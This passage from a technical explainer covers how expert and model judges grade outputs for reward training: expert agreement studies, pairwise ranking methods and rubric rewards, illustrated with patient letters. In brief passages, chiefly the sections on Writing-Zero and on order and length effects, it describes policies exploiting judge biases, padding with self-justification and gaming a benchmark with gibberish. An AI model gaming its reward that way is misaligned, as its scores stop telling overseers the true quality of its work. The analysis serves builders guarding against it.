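Pooled verdicts also leave out how strongly each doctor prefers one letter. Perhaps the three doctors only slightly prefer the frank letter, while the other two expect it to frighten patients into refusing treatment. A straight vote would then favour the frank letter, even though an average of the doctors' own ratings could favour the gentle one by a wide margin. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single value, so that a wide range reveals a hidden disagreement.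 A simpler precaution is to record who gave each verdict and under what instructions, so that researchers can later tell a split between cardiologists and family doctors from random error.

### How much experts agree

Two unrelated data sets from 2026 are named TASTE. One, from Anthropic, is about AI safety research proposals, and the other is about graphic design.

For the Anthropic data set in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores. The team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, so that two people who had persuaded each other could not inflate the measured agreement.

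Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% across all the revised scores. It rose to 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. When the researcher's two scores also differed by at least two points, agreement reached 83%, but there were fewer than 20 such pairs.

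The final benchmark contains 92 pairs that meet both conditions, and most of them compare proposals written for different research questions. The team estimates that another experienced researcher would match the labels 77% of the time. An alternative estimate of 83% uses only the 50 pairs in which a single outside researcher had scored both proposals. Both figures describe pairs that the team selected because one proposal seemed clearly better, so the 53% is a better guide for a random pair of proposals.

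The proposals in this study had already passed several rounds of automatic selection, which probably removed most of the obviously bad ones. An improvement loop also filters out bad candidates, so it will often have to choose between candidates that experts can't agree on, and more so the longer it runs. A single score may still help reject clearly worse candidates, even if it can't rank the good ones.

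Baig and colleagues also analysed transcripts of the discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| One researcher didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| They made different predictions, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
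| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

The first four causes account for 37% of the disagreements, many of which could be removed by clearer text, better instructions or more reading. Evidence could settle some of the disagreements that come from different predictions. But when people agree on the facts and weigh the qualities differently, more information may not resolve their disagreement, and the builder needs either a decision about priorities or separate scores for separate groups.

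This suggests a test in which four doctors score a few dozen of the letters alone, discuss them in pairs and score them again, while someone notes the reason for each disagreement. Each doctor should also rescore some of the same letters a week later. If doctors often contradict their own earlier scores, the builder can't treat every disagreement between doctors as a difference in values.

### Model judges on Anthropic's TASTE

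A judge can be consistent when people are not, but its verdicts may still differ from theirs. In the original study of Anthropic's TASTE, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and almost all the others scored within the range that guessing could produce. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting, and was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

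Fable 5 scored higher (69%) on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score, this implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. Baig and colleagues found that when two proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how closely each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points. The sample is tiny, but the result is worrying for loops, which nearly always compare answers to the same request.

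In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of the paper's authors agreed that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who, unlike the models, had a discussion first. A reader calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, so careful experts could exceed 77%.

Models that do well on other tasks can still be poor judges of these proposals. Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points in either direction, so the scores are too uncertain to rank the models reliably.

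Models do much better when research taste has a measurable result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives a model a fixed research problem and measures how much compute its experiments need to reach a given score. In a study with eight tasks and 24 experts, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). *TasteVal* tests the choice of experiments after someone has fixed the problem and its metric, while the researchers in Anthropic's study also had to judge whether a problem was worth solving. A model's success on *TasteVal* is therefore not evidence that it can make that judgment.

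### Designers on the graphic-design TASTE

The graphic-design data set in *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) can be used to compare how much designers agree on different qualities. Two panels of five professional designers compared images from four AI models on nine criteria, including colour harmony, typography and whether the layout matched the request, with 80 requests for each criterion.

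Zhu and colleagues recommend three checks before anyone trains on preference data. One is Kendall's τ, which compares two people's rankings:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and random rankings average 0. Across the criteria, the average τ between designers ranged from 0.10 for colour harmony to 0.22 for whether the requested text appeared correctly. Since the designers could not declare ties, two designers agree on (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs, or about 55% to 61%, which is slightly better than chance. Zhu and colleagues found that, by the same measure, people agree about as much when ranking films or kinds of sushi, and somewhat more when judging AI images in a photographic style.

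Another check is how clearly a panel prefers one image. The five designers were unanimous on 17% of pairs, split four to one on 36%, and split three to two on 47%. On average, a designer was on the majority side 74% of the time. Because each designer's own vote helps form the majority, five people flipping coins would be on the majority side 69% of the time, so 74% is only a modest gain over chance.

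The last check is the share of requests on which the majority's preferences form a cycle. With four images and five random rankings, this happens 21% of the time. The designers' rates were between 6% and 15%, but were clearly below the random rate on only four of the nine criteria. Zhu and colleagues conclude that designers share a weak common taste with individual variation, and are not divided into opposing camps.

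But low cycle rates alone can't rule out camps. If three designers always shared one ranking and the other two always shared its reverse, the majority would follow the larger camp and there would be no cycles. Checking whether the same people keep voting together is more informative. Zhu and colleagues compared individual designers and found one in each panel who disagreed with the others the most. That looks more like an outlier than a camp, but five people are too few to be sure.

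The team tested nine existing models as judges, and they matched the designers' majority at most 54.3% of the time. A small model trained on the designers' own verdicts reached 58.3% when it scored each image separately and 61.1% when it looked at both images together. This may be because designers notice some things only when they compare the images, which separate scores would miss. The evidence for this is weak, because most of the gain came from pairs on which the designers had split three to two. The model also improved on the four-to-one pairs but got slightly worse on the unanimous ones.

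The agreement figures suggest using different kinds of score for different qualities. Designers agree more about whether an image contains the right words than about whether its colours go together. Doctors will probably also agree more about whether the patient letter names the diagnosis than about whether its tone is right. A builder could reasonably start with a score for the diagnosis and give tone less influence until the doctors' agreement on it is known. The design data can't show which qualities conflict, because each criterion had its own set of requests. To find conflicts, the hospital should have its doctors judge every quality on the same letters.

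### Many good answers to one request

The designers may split three to two without really disagreeing. They had to choose the left or the right image, so if both were equally good, they would have split more or less at random. A builder who offers only two choices can't distinguish this from a real conflict of taste. Adding the options "both are good" and "neither is good" is easy and helps to separate the two cases.

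A self-improvement loop can exaggerate small differences in score, as GRPO does. Suppose a judge gives a brisk letter 7.1 and a warm letter 7.0, but doctors would happily send either. A search that keeps only the highest-scoring letter drops the warm one. Training that simply maximises the average score would eventually make the model write only brisk letters.

Developers often restrain training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each letter by a factor proportional to exp(score/β). Suppose the two letters start out equally likely:

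| β | Probability of brisk letter ÷ probability of warm letter |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 |
| 0.02 | 148 |

With a weak penalty, a score difference of a tenth of a point almost eliminates the warm letter. If the judge had given both letters the same score, they would have stayed equally likely for any β above zero. The loss of variety therefore comes from treating the judge's small preference as a real difference in quality.

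This also happens in practice. Kirk and colleagues, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), found that training language models against a learned reward made their outputs much less varied than ordinary fine-tuning on examples did. Those models are now old, and losing variety can be an improvement, as it would be for the hospital if most of the lost letters were bad.

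To test for this before building the loop, the hospital can ask three doctors with different styles to write a letter for the same patient, and ask other doctors whether each letter is fit to send. The judge should give the acceptable letters similar scores. If the judge consistently scores one style higher, by more than its scores normally vary when it regrades the same letter, the loop will push every letter towards that style.

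The builder can also do a short trial run as a check, saving ten letters for each of several patients before training and ten more afterwards. Doctors then count the different acceptable approaches in each set. If the average score rises while that count falls, the builder can round the scores so that small differences count as ties, or stop rewarding improvements above the level at which doctors would send the letter.

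## Grading by comparing pairs

In the graphic-design study, a small model matched the designers' choices better when it looked at both images together than when it scored each one alone. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed something similar in people, who tell two things apart more reliably than they assign a value to one. For this reason, many improvement loops now ask a judge only which of two outputs is better and compute a reward from the verdicts.

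Scoring responses separately causes particular trouble late in training. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that as a policy improves, its responses become more alike and a judge's scores fall within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. When the judge rescored the same response, its scores varied about as much as they did between different responses. GRPO then turns this noise into advantages as large as those from real differences in quality.

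### From verdicts to a reward

For the letter about atrial fibrillation, the procedure has four steps:

1. The policy writes several letters from the same patient record.
2. The judge compares pairs of letters, preferably seeing each pair in both orders.
3. A program turns the verdicts into a ranking, or into the share of comparisons that each letter won.
4. The program turns the ranks or shares into rewards, and training continues as it would with any other reward.

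ArenaRL uses a simple formula for the last step. If there are N letters and the best has rank 0, then

rᵢ = 1 − rankᵢ / (N − 1)

GRPO then computes the advantages as usual. With four letters, the result is always the same:

| Rank | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (best) | 1 | +1.34 |
| 1 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| 2 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| 3 (worst) | 0 | −1.34 |

*ArenaFlow* (2026) keeps this formula and uses the advantage as a starting point for assigning credit to parts of an agent's work.

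Ranking removes the judge's scale, but the rewards then don't show how good the letters are. If all four omit the warning about bleeding, the best of them still gets +1.34, so the builder needs a separate gate for the warning. If all four are equally good and the judge can't declare a tie, the ranking is arbitrary and the policy learns from noise. The average reward is 0.5 in every group, however much the policy improves, so the builder has to measure progress by comparing new letters with a fixed set saved before training.

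### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns verdicts into scores. It gives each letter a score r and predicts

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two letters with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring letter a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded verdicts most likely. Developers commonly train a neural network to produce these scores from the text, so that the network can score a new letter without comparing it with another. The comparisons then serve only as training data, and the policy optimises an ordinary scalar reward.

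The model assumes that one number per letter determines the odds of every verdict. If A beats B three times out of four and B beats C three times out of four, both at odds of 3 to 1, then A must beat C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Real verdicts may not follow this rule, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the model cannot represent preference cycles.

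Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding five points to every letter's score changes none of them. A score therefore can't show whether a letter is fit to send. In a small data set, a letter may also win all its comparisons. It then has no finite best-fitting score, because a higher score always makes its record more likely. The builder has to collect more verdicts or penalise extreme scores.

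The basic model also assumes that the order of the letters has no effect. A builder can relax this by adding a constant b for whichever letter comes first:

P(A beats B when A comes first) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B + b)

If a judge picks the first of two equally good letters 60% of the time, b is about 0.41, so coming first helps a letter as much as a real lead of 0.41 points.

### How many comparisons a group needs

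Comparing every pair among N responses takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 120 for 16 responses. Comparing one response, the anchor, with each of the others takes only 15. A knockout tournament also takes 15, because each match eliminates one response. Judging each pair in both orders doubles these numbers.

These savings make the rankings less reliable. If the judge compares each letter only with an anchor, it has little basis for ranking two letters that both beat the anchor. A knockout eliminates half the letters in the first round, so an excellent letter that meets the best one there can finish among the weakest. ArenaRL combines the two methods. It compares every response with an anchor, which the policy writes by always choosing its most probable next token, and uses the results to seed a knockout so that strong responses meet in later rounds.

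Zhang and colleagues used each of five methods to train an 8-billion-parameter model to plan trips, with groups of eight responses. The win rates below exclude ties and come from two model judges, which compared the model's plans with reference plans from strong commercial models. Before reinforcement learning, the win rate was 16.4%.

| Method | Comparisons for 16 responses | Win rate after training with groups of 8 |
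|---|---|---|
| One anchor | 15 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (responses with equal records meet) | 32 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination (two defeats to leave) | 30 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 30 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 120 | 32.9% |

The test had 250 requests, so each win rate has a standard error of roughly three points. That is too large to rank methods with similar win rates, but the seeded knockout shows no sign of having lost much by making 14 comparisons per group of eight instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

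With groups of 16, the seeded knockout reached 41.8%, while GRPO with separately scored responses stayed at 16.4%. On three writing benchmarks, ArenaRL averaged 80.3 and GRPO 73.6. These gaps overstate what comparison alone achieved, because GRPO's judge saw only the final answer, while ArenaRL's also saw each response's reasoning and tool use, which the travel test also graded. The model that judged during training was also one of the two evaluators, although human verdicts agreed with the evaluators' 73.9% of the time.

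A builder can also put the whole group of responses into one prompt. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the policy score all its own responses at once and trains it to rank them using Kendall's τ against known preferences. This needs only one call per group, but the prompt gets longer with every response, so it suits letters better than long research reports.

### Competing with the policy's own responses

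*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares responses with a single reference instead of ranking them. The policy writes 16 responses, and the program picks one at random as the reference. A response that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and any other gets −1. If 13 or more of the 16 verdicts go the same way, the program drops the prompt, because the reference was probably unusually strong or weak. The team considered using the best response from an earlier round as the reference, but the policy soon wrote better ones. A reference from the current group improves along with the policy.

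The judge is a language model that writes principles for the comparison, criticises both responses, and gives each a score from 0 to 10. The team compared it with a conventional scalar reward model, starting once from a base model and once from a model fine-tuned on examples.

| Training | In-house writing test | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| Base model + scalar reward | 2.83 | 8.87 |
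| Base model + pairwise reward | 3.84 | 8.29 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3.31 | 8.56 |
| Fine-tuned model + scalar reward | 3.69 | 8.77 |
| Fine-tuned model + pairwise reward | 3.93 | 8.68 |

The two tests rank the two rewards differently. Jia and colleagues distrust WritingBench here because the base model trained on the scalar reward had begun to write gibberish and still got the highest score. But their own test relies on a reward model they trained on human preferences. People also compared the two versions of the fine-tuned model on 166 requests, but the result was too close to show which reward is better. They preferred the pairwise version 28 times and the scalar version 18 times, and rated the two equal 120 times.

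The evidence on padding is clearer. When training started from the base model, the pairwise reward led to responses with 86% less self-justification, meaning text that explains how well the response meets the request. Yet the pairwise judge was less accurate on one set of human preferences about creative writing, where it picked the preferred response 57.5% of the time, against 64.7% for the scalar model, which had far more training data. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will work when a policy optimises against it. The two runs also used different training algorithms, so the comparison format may not account for all of the reduction.

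A single random reference gives a noisy estimate of how often a response would beat the policy's typical output. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) builds its training objective on this quantity. It starts from a preference model P(y ≻ y′), which reads two responses together and gives the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y. The chance that y beats a policy π is the average over the responses that π would write:

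P(y ≻ π) = average of P(y ≻ y′), with y′ drawn from π

The chance that one policy beats another is the average chance that a response from the first beats a response from the second. Nash learning looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium because, if two players both use that policy, neither can gain by switching alone.

In the earlier example of five doctors, Bradley-Terry gives the gentle letter the highest score. The Nash policy instead always writes the frank letter, which beats each of the others by three votes to two, and removing the vague letter doesn't change this. If three letters beat each other in a perfect cycle, the Nash policy writes each a third of the time.

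Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this gives the game a single equilibrium, so training has a definite target. But any bias in the preference model carries over to the equilibrium. Like any majority vote, the equilibrium also doesn't reflect how strongly people prefer one letter to another.

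### Criteria that fit the pair

When a judge gives a verdict without reasons, its faults are hard to diagnose. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the judge choose criteria for each pair of responses. A fixed guideline, the meta-rubric, sets out general principles, how to weight criteria, and which failures are unacceptable. The judge lists the important differences between the two responses, then writes weighted criteria that address them. It gives a verdict from −2 to +2 on each criterion, and ordinary code computes the weighted average.

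Suppose letter A explains the bleeding risk much better and letter B is slightly warmer. The judge gives the explanation a weight of 3 and a verdict of +2, and warmth a weight of 1 and a verdict of −1. A's score against B is then (3 × 2 − 1 × 1) / 4 = 1.25. A program separately checks requirements such as a word limit and adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each.

During training, the system compares each response with one anchor from the same group, as *Writing-Zero* does. The team trained with three different rewards, changing nothing else, and averaged the results over five public benchmarks.

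| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 68.4 |
| Same rubric principles, one response at a time | 69.4 |
| Criteria adapted to each pair | 71.3 |

Comparing the last two rows is more informative than most comparisons in this field because the grading format changes while the principles stay the same. But 2.1 of the 2.9 points gained over the scalar model come from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2. The score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, fell from 82.2 to 81.2. The team reports one run for each reward on one in-house model.

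Looking at both responses before choosing criteria also made the judge more accurate. The full system agreed with people 82.3% of the time on a set of Chinese user preferences, compared with 75.5% when the judge wrote its criteria from the request alone. Skipping the explicit list of differences reduced agreement to 80.6%.

A builder can audit the record of each verdict, but the scores are no longer on a common scale. One letter may earn 1.25 against the anchor mainly for explaining risk, and another may earn 0.9 mainly for kindness. Training treats the first as better, although the judge never compared the two and used different criteria for each. Judging also takes a lot of computation. In the main run, it used 128 graphics processors and took 45% of the time in each training step, more than writing the responses did.

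### What lawyers' comparisons recovered in JudgmentBench

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two grading methods using the same experts and tasks. The team took 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a closing checklist or analysing a motion to dismiss, from a benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey, which included rubrics written by legal experts. They recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience.

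To have intended quality levels to check the grades against, the team instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write each document at an "intermediate", "good" or "excellent" level on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. The team generated 50 versions per level. For each task, a lawyer saw one document from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better document in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyers alternated between methods from task to task, producing 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

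| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgments that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation is based on all the lawyers' judgments on a task, pooled to rank the three levels by average score for rubrics and by Bradley-Terry score for comparisons. Pooling turns a modest individual advantage into a near-perfect ranking. Each pair of levels had about 17 verdicts per task. If 17 people each choose correctly 67% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right about 93% of the time. A training loop that uses one verdict per pair gets accuracy closer to 67%. Two lawyers favoured the same level only 55% of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the documents.

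The time saving also depends on the number of documents. With three documents, scoring each one with a rubric and comparing every pair both require three judgments. With 16, at the median times, rubric scoring would take about 76 minutes and comparing every pair would take almost four hours. Using one document as an anchor and comparing the other 15 with it would take 29 minutes.

The way the levels were constructed limits what the result can show, because the higher-level document was longer in 99.3% of pairs. A lawyer who just preferred longer documents would have recovered the intended order almost perfectly. To test this, Yang and colleagues had Claude rewrite the lower-level documents to be longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers who had judged the original pairs then judged 300 of the altered ones.

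The share preferring the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helps the longer document by L and everything else helps the excellent one by Q, then

0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 and 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so about two thirds of the lawyers' original preference above chance is associated with length. With length balanced, they would choose the excellent document 57% of the time. That is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, although the team did not rescore the altered pairs with the rubrics. The estimate is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the share of the preference not associated with length is roughly 6% to 57%. Some of the length effect may also be legitimate, because a longer legal analysis can cover more exceptions and the rewriting may have added useful content.

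The results by experience give another reason to doubt the levels. Lawyers with four to seven years in practice chose the higher-level document 74% of the time, but those with at least 20 years chose it only 56% of the time. If the levels tracked legal quality well, the most senior lawyers should not have chosen it least often. Only seven lawyers were in that group, so this is a warning sign and not a finding about senior lawyers in general.

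The supplied rubrics also limit the result. When JudgmentBench compared two documents on a single criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties, so most criteria did little to separate the levels. The rubrics do seem to have covered the right subjects, since 80% of the items in a sample of five rubrics matched one of the six constructed qualities, usually completeness. Removing penalties barely helped the human scores but greatly improved GPT-5.4's, because that model deducted more points from the higher-level documents. Other rubrics might therefore do much better. JudgmentBench shows only that comparisons recovered this order better than these rubrics did, and it did not train a model on either signal.

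### Order and length effects

All eight language models that Yang and colleagues tested as judges also identified the levels more accurately when comparing documents. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher-level document 89% of the time, far more often than the lawyers did, but this does not show that it judges legal work better than they do. A loop using this judge would steadily push towards the features that distinguish the constructed levels, including length, even though experienced lawyers only weakly prefer them.

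*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi et al., 2025) examines whether comparison makes a judge's biases worse. Comparison could do so by hiding how small a difference is. Suppose a judge gives longer letters an extra tenth of a point out of ten. If two letters are otherwise equal, separate scores of 7.1 and 7.0 show that the difference is small. In a comparison, the longer letter wins, and the win counts as much as one over a dreadful letter. In a group of equally good letters, the ranking could follow length alone. GRPO's normalisation can also exaggerate small differences between separate scores.

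The order of the responses also affects the verdict, and builders can't assume which position a judge will favour. Jia and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the first response about 60% of the time, while an early version of their *Writing-Zero* judge favoured the second. Judging both orders and accepting only consistent verdicts stops position from deciding the winner. If two letters are equally good and the judge picks the first 60% of the time, each letter wins in both orders 24% of the time, and the verdicts contradict each other 52% of the time. The Open Rubric System records contradictions as "Same". During training, the share of "Same" verdicts rose from about 30% to 45%, so judging twice often produced no preference, which is more useful than an arbitrary winner when the responses are that similar.

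In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to both write and judge responses, rewarding each response for its share of wins over the others. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general question answering, rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. Without the precaution of swapping the order of the responses, the judge came to favour the second one and the win rate reached only 54.0%, less than a quarter of the gain.

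To protect against length bias, they ignore pairs in which the two texts differ in length by more than about 20%, and multiply each win by the loser's length divided by the winner's. A 110-word letter that beats a 100-word letter therefore earns 0.91 of a win. Without these rules, the model's summaries grew past 1,000 tokens within a few rounds of training, instead of staying around 600.

The rule treats extra length as a fault, which may be right for summaries and wrong for legal analysis. For patient letters, the hospital can set an acceptable length range, reject letters outside it, and let the judge compare the rest. Before training starts, it can also run the test from JudgmentBench. It takes a few dozen pairs with a clear winner and pads the weaker letter with sentences that add no information until it is longer than the other. If the judge often changes its verdict, it is rewarding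 length, and judging each pair in both orders won't fix that.

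## Grading with a rubric

Comparing two letters about atrial fibrillation doesn't show whether either is fit to send. Marking each letter against written criteria gives it a score of its own and shows where it lost points, but someone has to write the criteria.

### From criteria to a score

Grading with a rubric usually takes four steps:

1. An expert or a language model writes criteria for the prompt.
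2. The author gives each criterion a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault.
3. A judge marks every response on every criterion.
4. A program combines the marks into one reward.

The usual formula is

score = (weights of wanted criteria met + absolute weights of unwanted criteria avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights)

Suppose the rubric for the letter has two wanted criteria, explaining the stroke risk (weight 5) and saying when to call an ambulance (weight 3), and one unwanted criterion, telling the patient to stop the blood-thinning tablets once they feel well (weight −4). The absolute weights add up to 12. A letter that explains the stroke risk but omits the ambulance advice and tells the patient to stop the tablets scores 5/12. Without the advice to stop the tablets, it scores (5 + 4)/12, or 9/12.

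If the policy writes four letters for the same patient, GRPO turns their scores into these advantages:

| Letter | Explains stroke risk | Says when to call an ambulance | Avoids the dangerous advice | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | 5/12 | −1.52 |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | 9/12 | +1.18 |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | 8/12 | +0.51 |
| D | No | Yes | Yes | 7/12 | −0.17 |

Letter C contains the dangerous advice, but its advantage is positive, so training makes letters like it more likely. A weight of −6 would make the advantage negative here, but perhaps not in a group where the other letters were worse, so a fault this serious should be handled by a gate.

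Some rubrics subtract the weight of each fault and divide by the total weight of the wanted items alone, which gives the four letters 1/8, 5/8, 4/8 and 3/8. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages are the same as under the usual formula. The choice matters when someone reads the scores directly or sets a pass mark. A blank page scores 4/12 under the usual formula, because it contains no faults, and 0 when faults are subtracted.

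*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) words each fault as something the response avoids and gives it a positive weight, which has the same effect as the usual formula. The wording is easy to get wrong. One of the paper's example rubrics lists a fault as not mentioning the risks of a treatment, so "yes" means the response has the fault. Another lists something the answer must not assume, so "yes" means the response avoids the fault. A program that treats "yes" the same way for both would reward one of the faults.

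A weighted sum also doesn't account for how well each criterion separates the current responses, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. If all four letters explain the stroke risk, that criterion has no effect on the advantages, even though it has the largest weight. Their method uses a model from educational testing to estimate how hard each criterion is to meet and how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. The model treats the marks as evidence about one underlying quality, which is reasonable for several criteria about the stroke risk but less so for a rubric that covers both frankness and kindness.

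### What HealthBench measures

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known rubric for medical advice. It tests how safely and helpfully a model responds in 5,000 realistic medical conversations. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, almost ten per conversation. A judge model grades each response against its criteria, and the results give an overall score and separate scores for five aspects of quality.

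Physicians also judged whether some of the responses met particular criteria. *RubriX* (2026), which tests a fast rubric judge, uses 29,511 of these judgments, each from two to five physicians. A builder can use such judgments to check a rubric judge before using it in training.

A high HealthBench score shows that a response contains what physicians asked for, but not that patients do better. The hospital also can't reuse most of the criteria, because they concern other conversations. Writing new ones takes a lot of expert time. Chen and colleagues cite ExpertLongBench, another professional benchmark, which needed more than ten hours of expert work per task.

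### Rubrics as training rewards

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, in a separate run, on about 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI models wrote a rubric for each prompt based on a reference answer. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, used them to judge 16 responses to each prompt. In the main baseline, the same judge rated each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

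The best rubric method beat this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science, in relative terms. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench responses, so some of the larger gain may reflect the judge's biases. The GPQA gain is harder to explain that way, because the test's questions have known answers.

A smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

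| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Adding either a reference answer or a rubric to the plain rating raised the score by about 8 points, and adding both raised it by 12. A builder who already has good reference answers should therefore expect a rubric to help less than the headline comparison suggests.

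*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses rubrics to choose training pairs. For each of 130,000 user requests, a 72-billion-parameter model looked at responses of varying quality, listed the ways a response could fail, and turned these into weighted yes-or-no questions. The same model then scored two new responses to the request on each question. The team kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one question and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the response with the higher weighted average.

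The baselines used the same training method but differed in how they chose the better response. One used a single score from the 72-billion-parameter judge, and others used preference-trained reward models, including Skywork. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test general helpfulness.

| Training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval (length-adjusted) |
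|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The checklist was the only method that improved all five benchmarks. The most informative comparison is with the same judge used without a checklist, which made the model worse on every benchmark. But Skywork did better on both tests of general helpfulness, so the paper's title is too broad. When the team started from a model without instruction training, the checklist also did worse on FollowBench than ordinary fine-tuning (51.7 against 55.8).

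Rubicon, another 2025 project, trained a model using a large collection of rubrics prepared in advance. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared the released Rubicon model with the Qwen model it was trained from. Rubicon did better on several open-ended tests, especially Arena-Hard, but worse on IFEval and another test of following instructions. The team that made this comparison has a competing method. Still, the contrast with the checklist study makes sense, because a checklist drawn from the user's request covers its detailed instructions and a reusable rubric may not.

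Small experiments can also work. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 320 prompts with expert-written criteria. On 81 other prompts, the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, and responses became a third shorter. The team used those 81 prompts to choose the best version of the model, so the true gain is probably somewhat smaller.

### Who should write the criteria

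In the HealthBench experiment, rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers did as well as the physicians' own. The model's lead of 1.1 points is too small to mean much. Rubrics that the same model wrote from reference answers scored 35.9% in this experiment and 37.2% in another of Gunjal and colleagues' comparisons, which gives some idea of how much results vary.

Experts have a much clearer advantage in *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,147 pairs of responses, many chosen because the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Two people wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer kept the ones they agreed on. Model judges that wrote their own criteria chose the better response about 58% of the time at best. Using the human criteria raised accuracy by about 27 points, and giving the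 models more computation did not close the gap.

Models often missed requirements that the user hadn't stated. For example, a walking tour for elderly people should include places to rest. Similarly, the hospital's doctors would know that a patient who lives alone needs different emergency advice.

The results are compatible because the models had different information. In *RubricBench*, the models saw only the request, while Gunjal and colleagues gave them a good answer to draw the criteria from. The *RubricBench* pairs were also unusually misleading, so the advantage of human criteria might be smaller on ordinary pairs.

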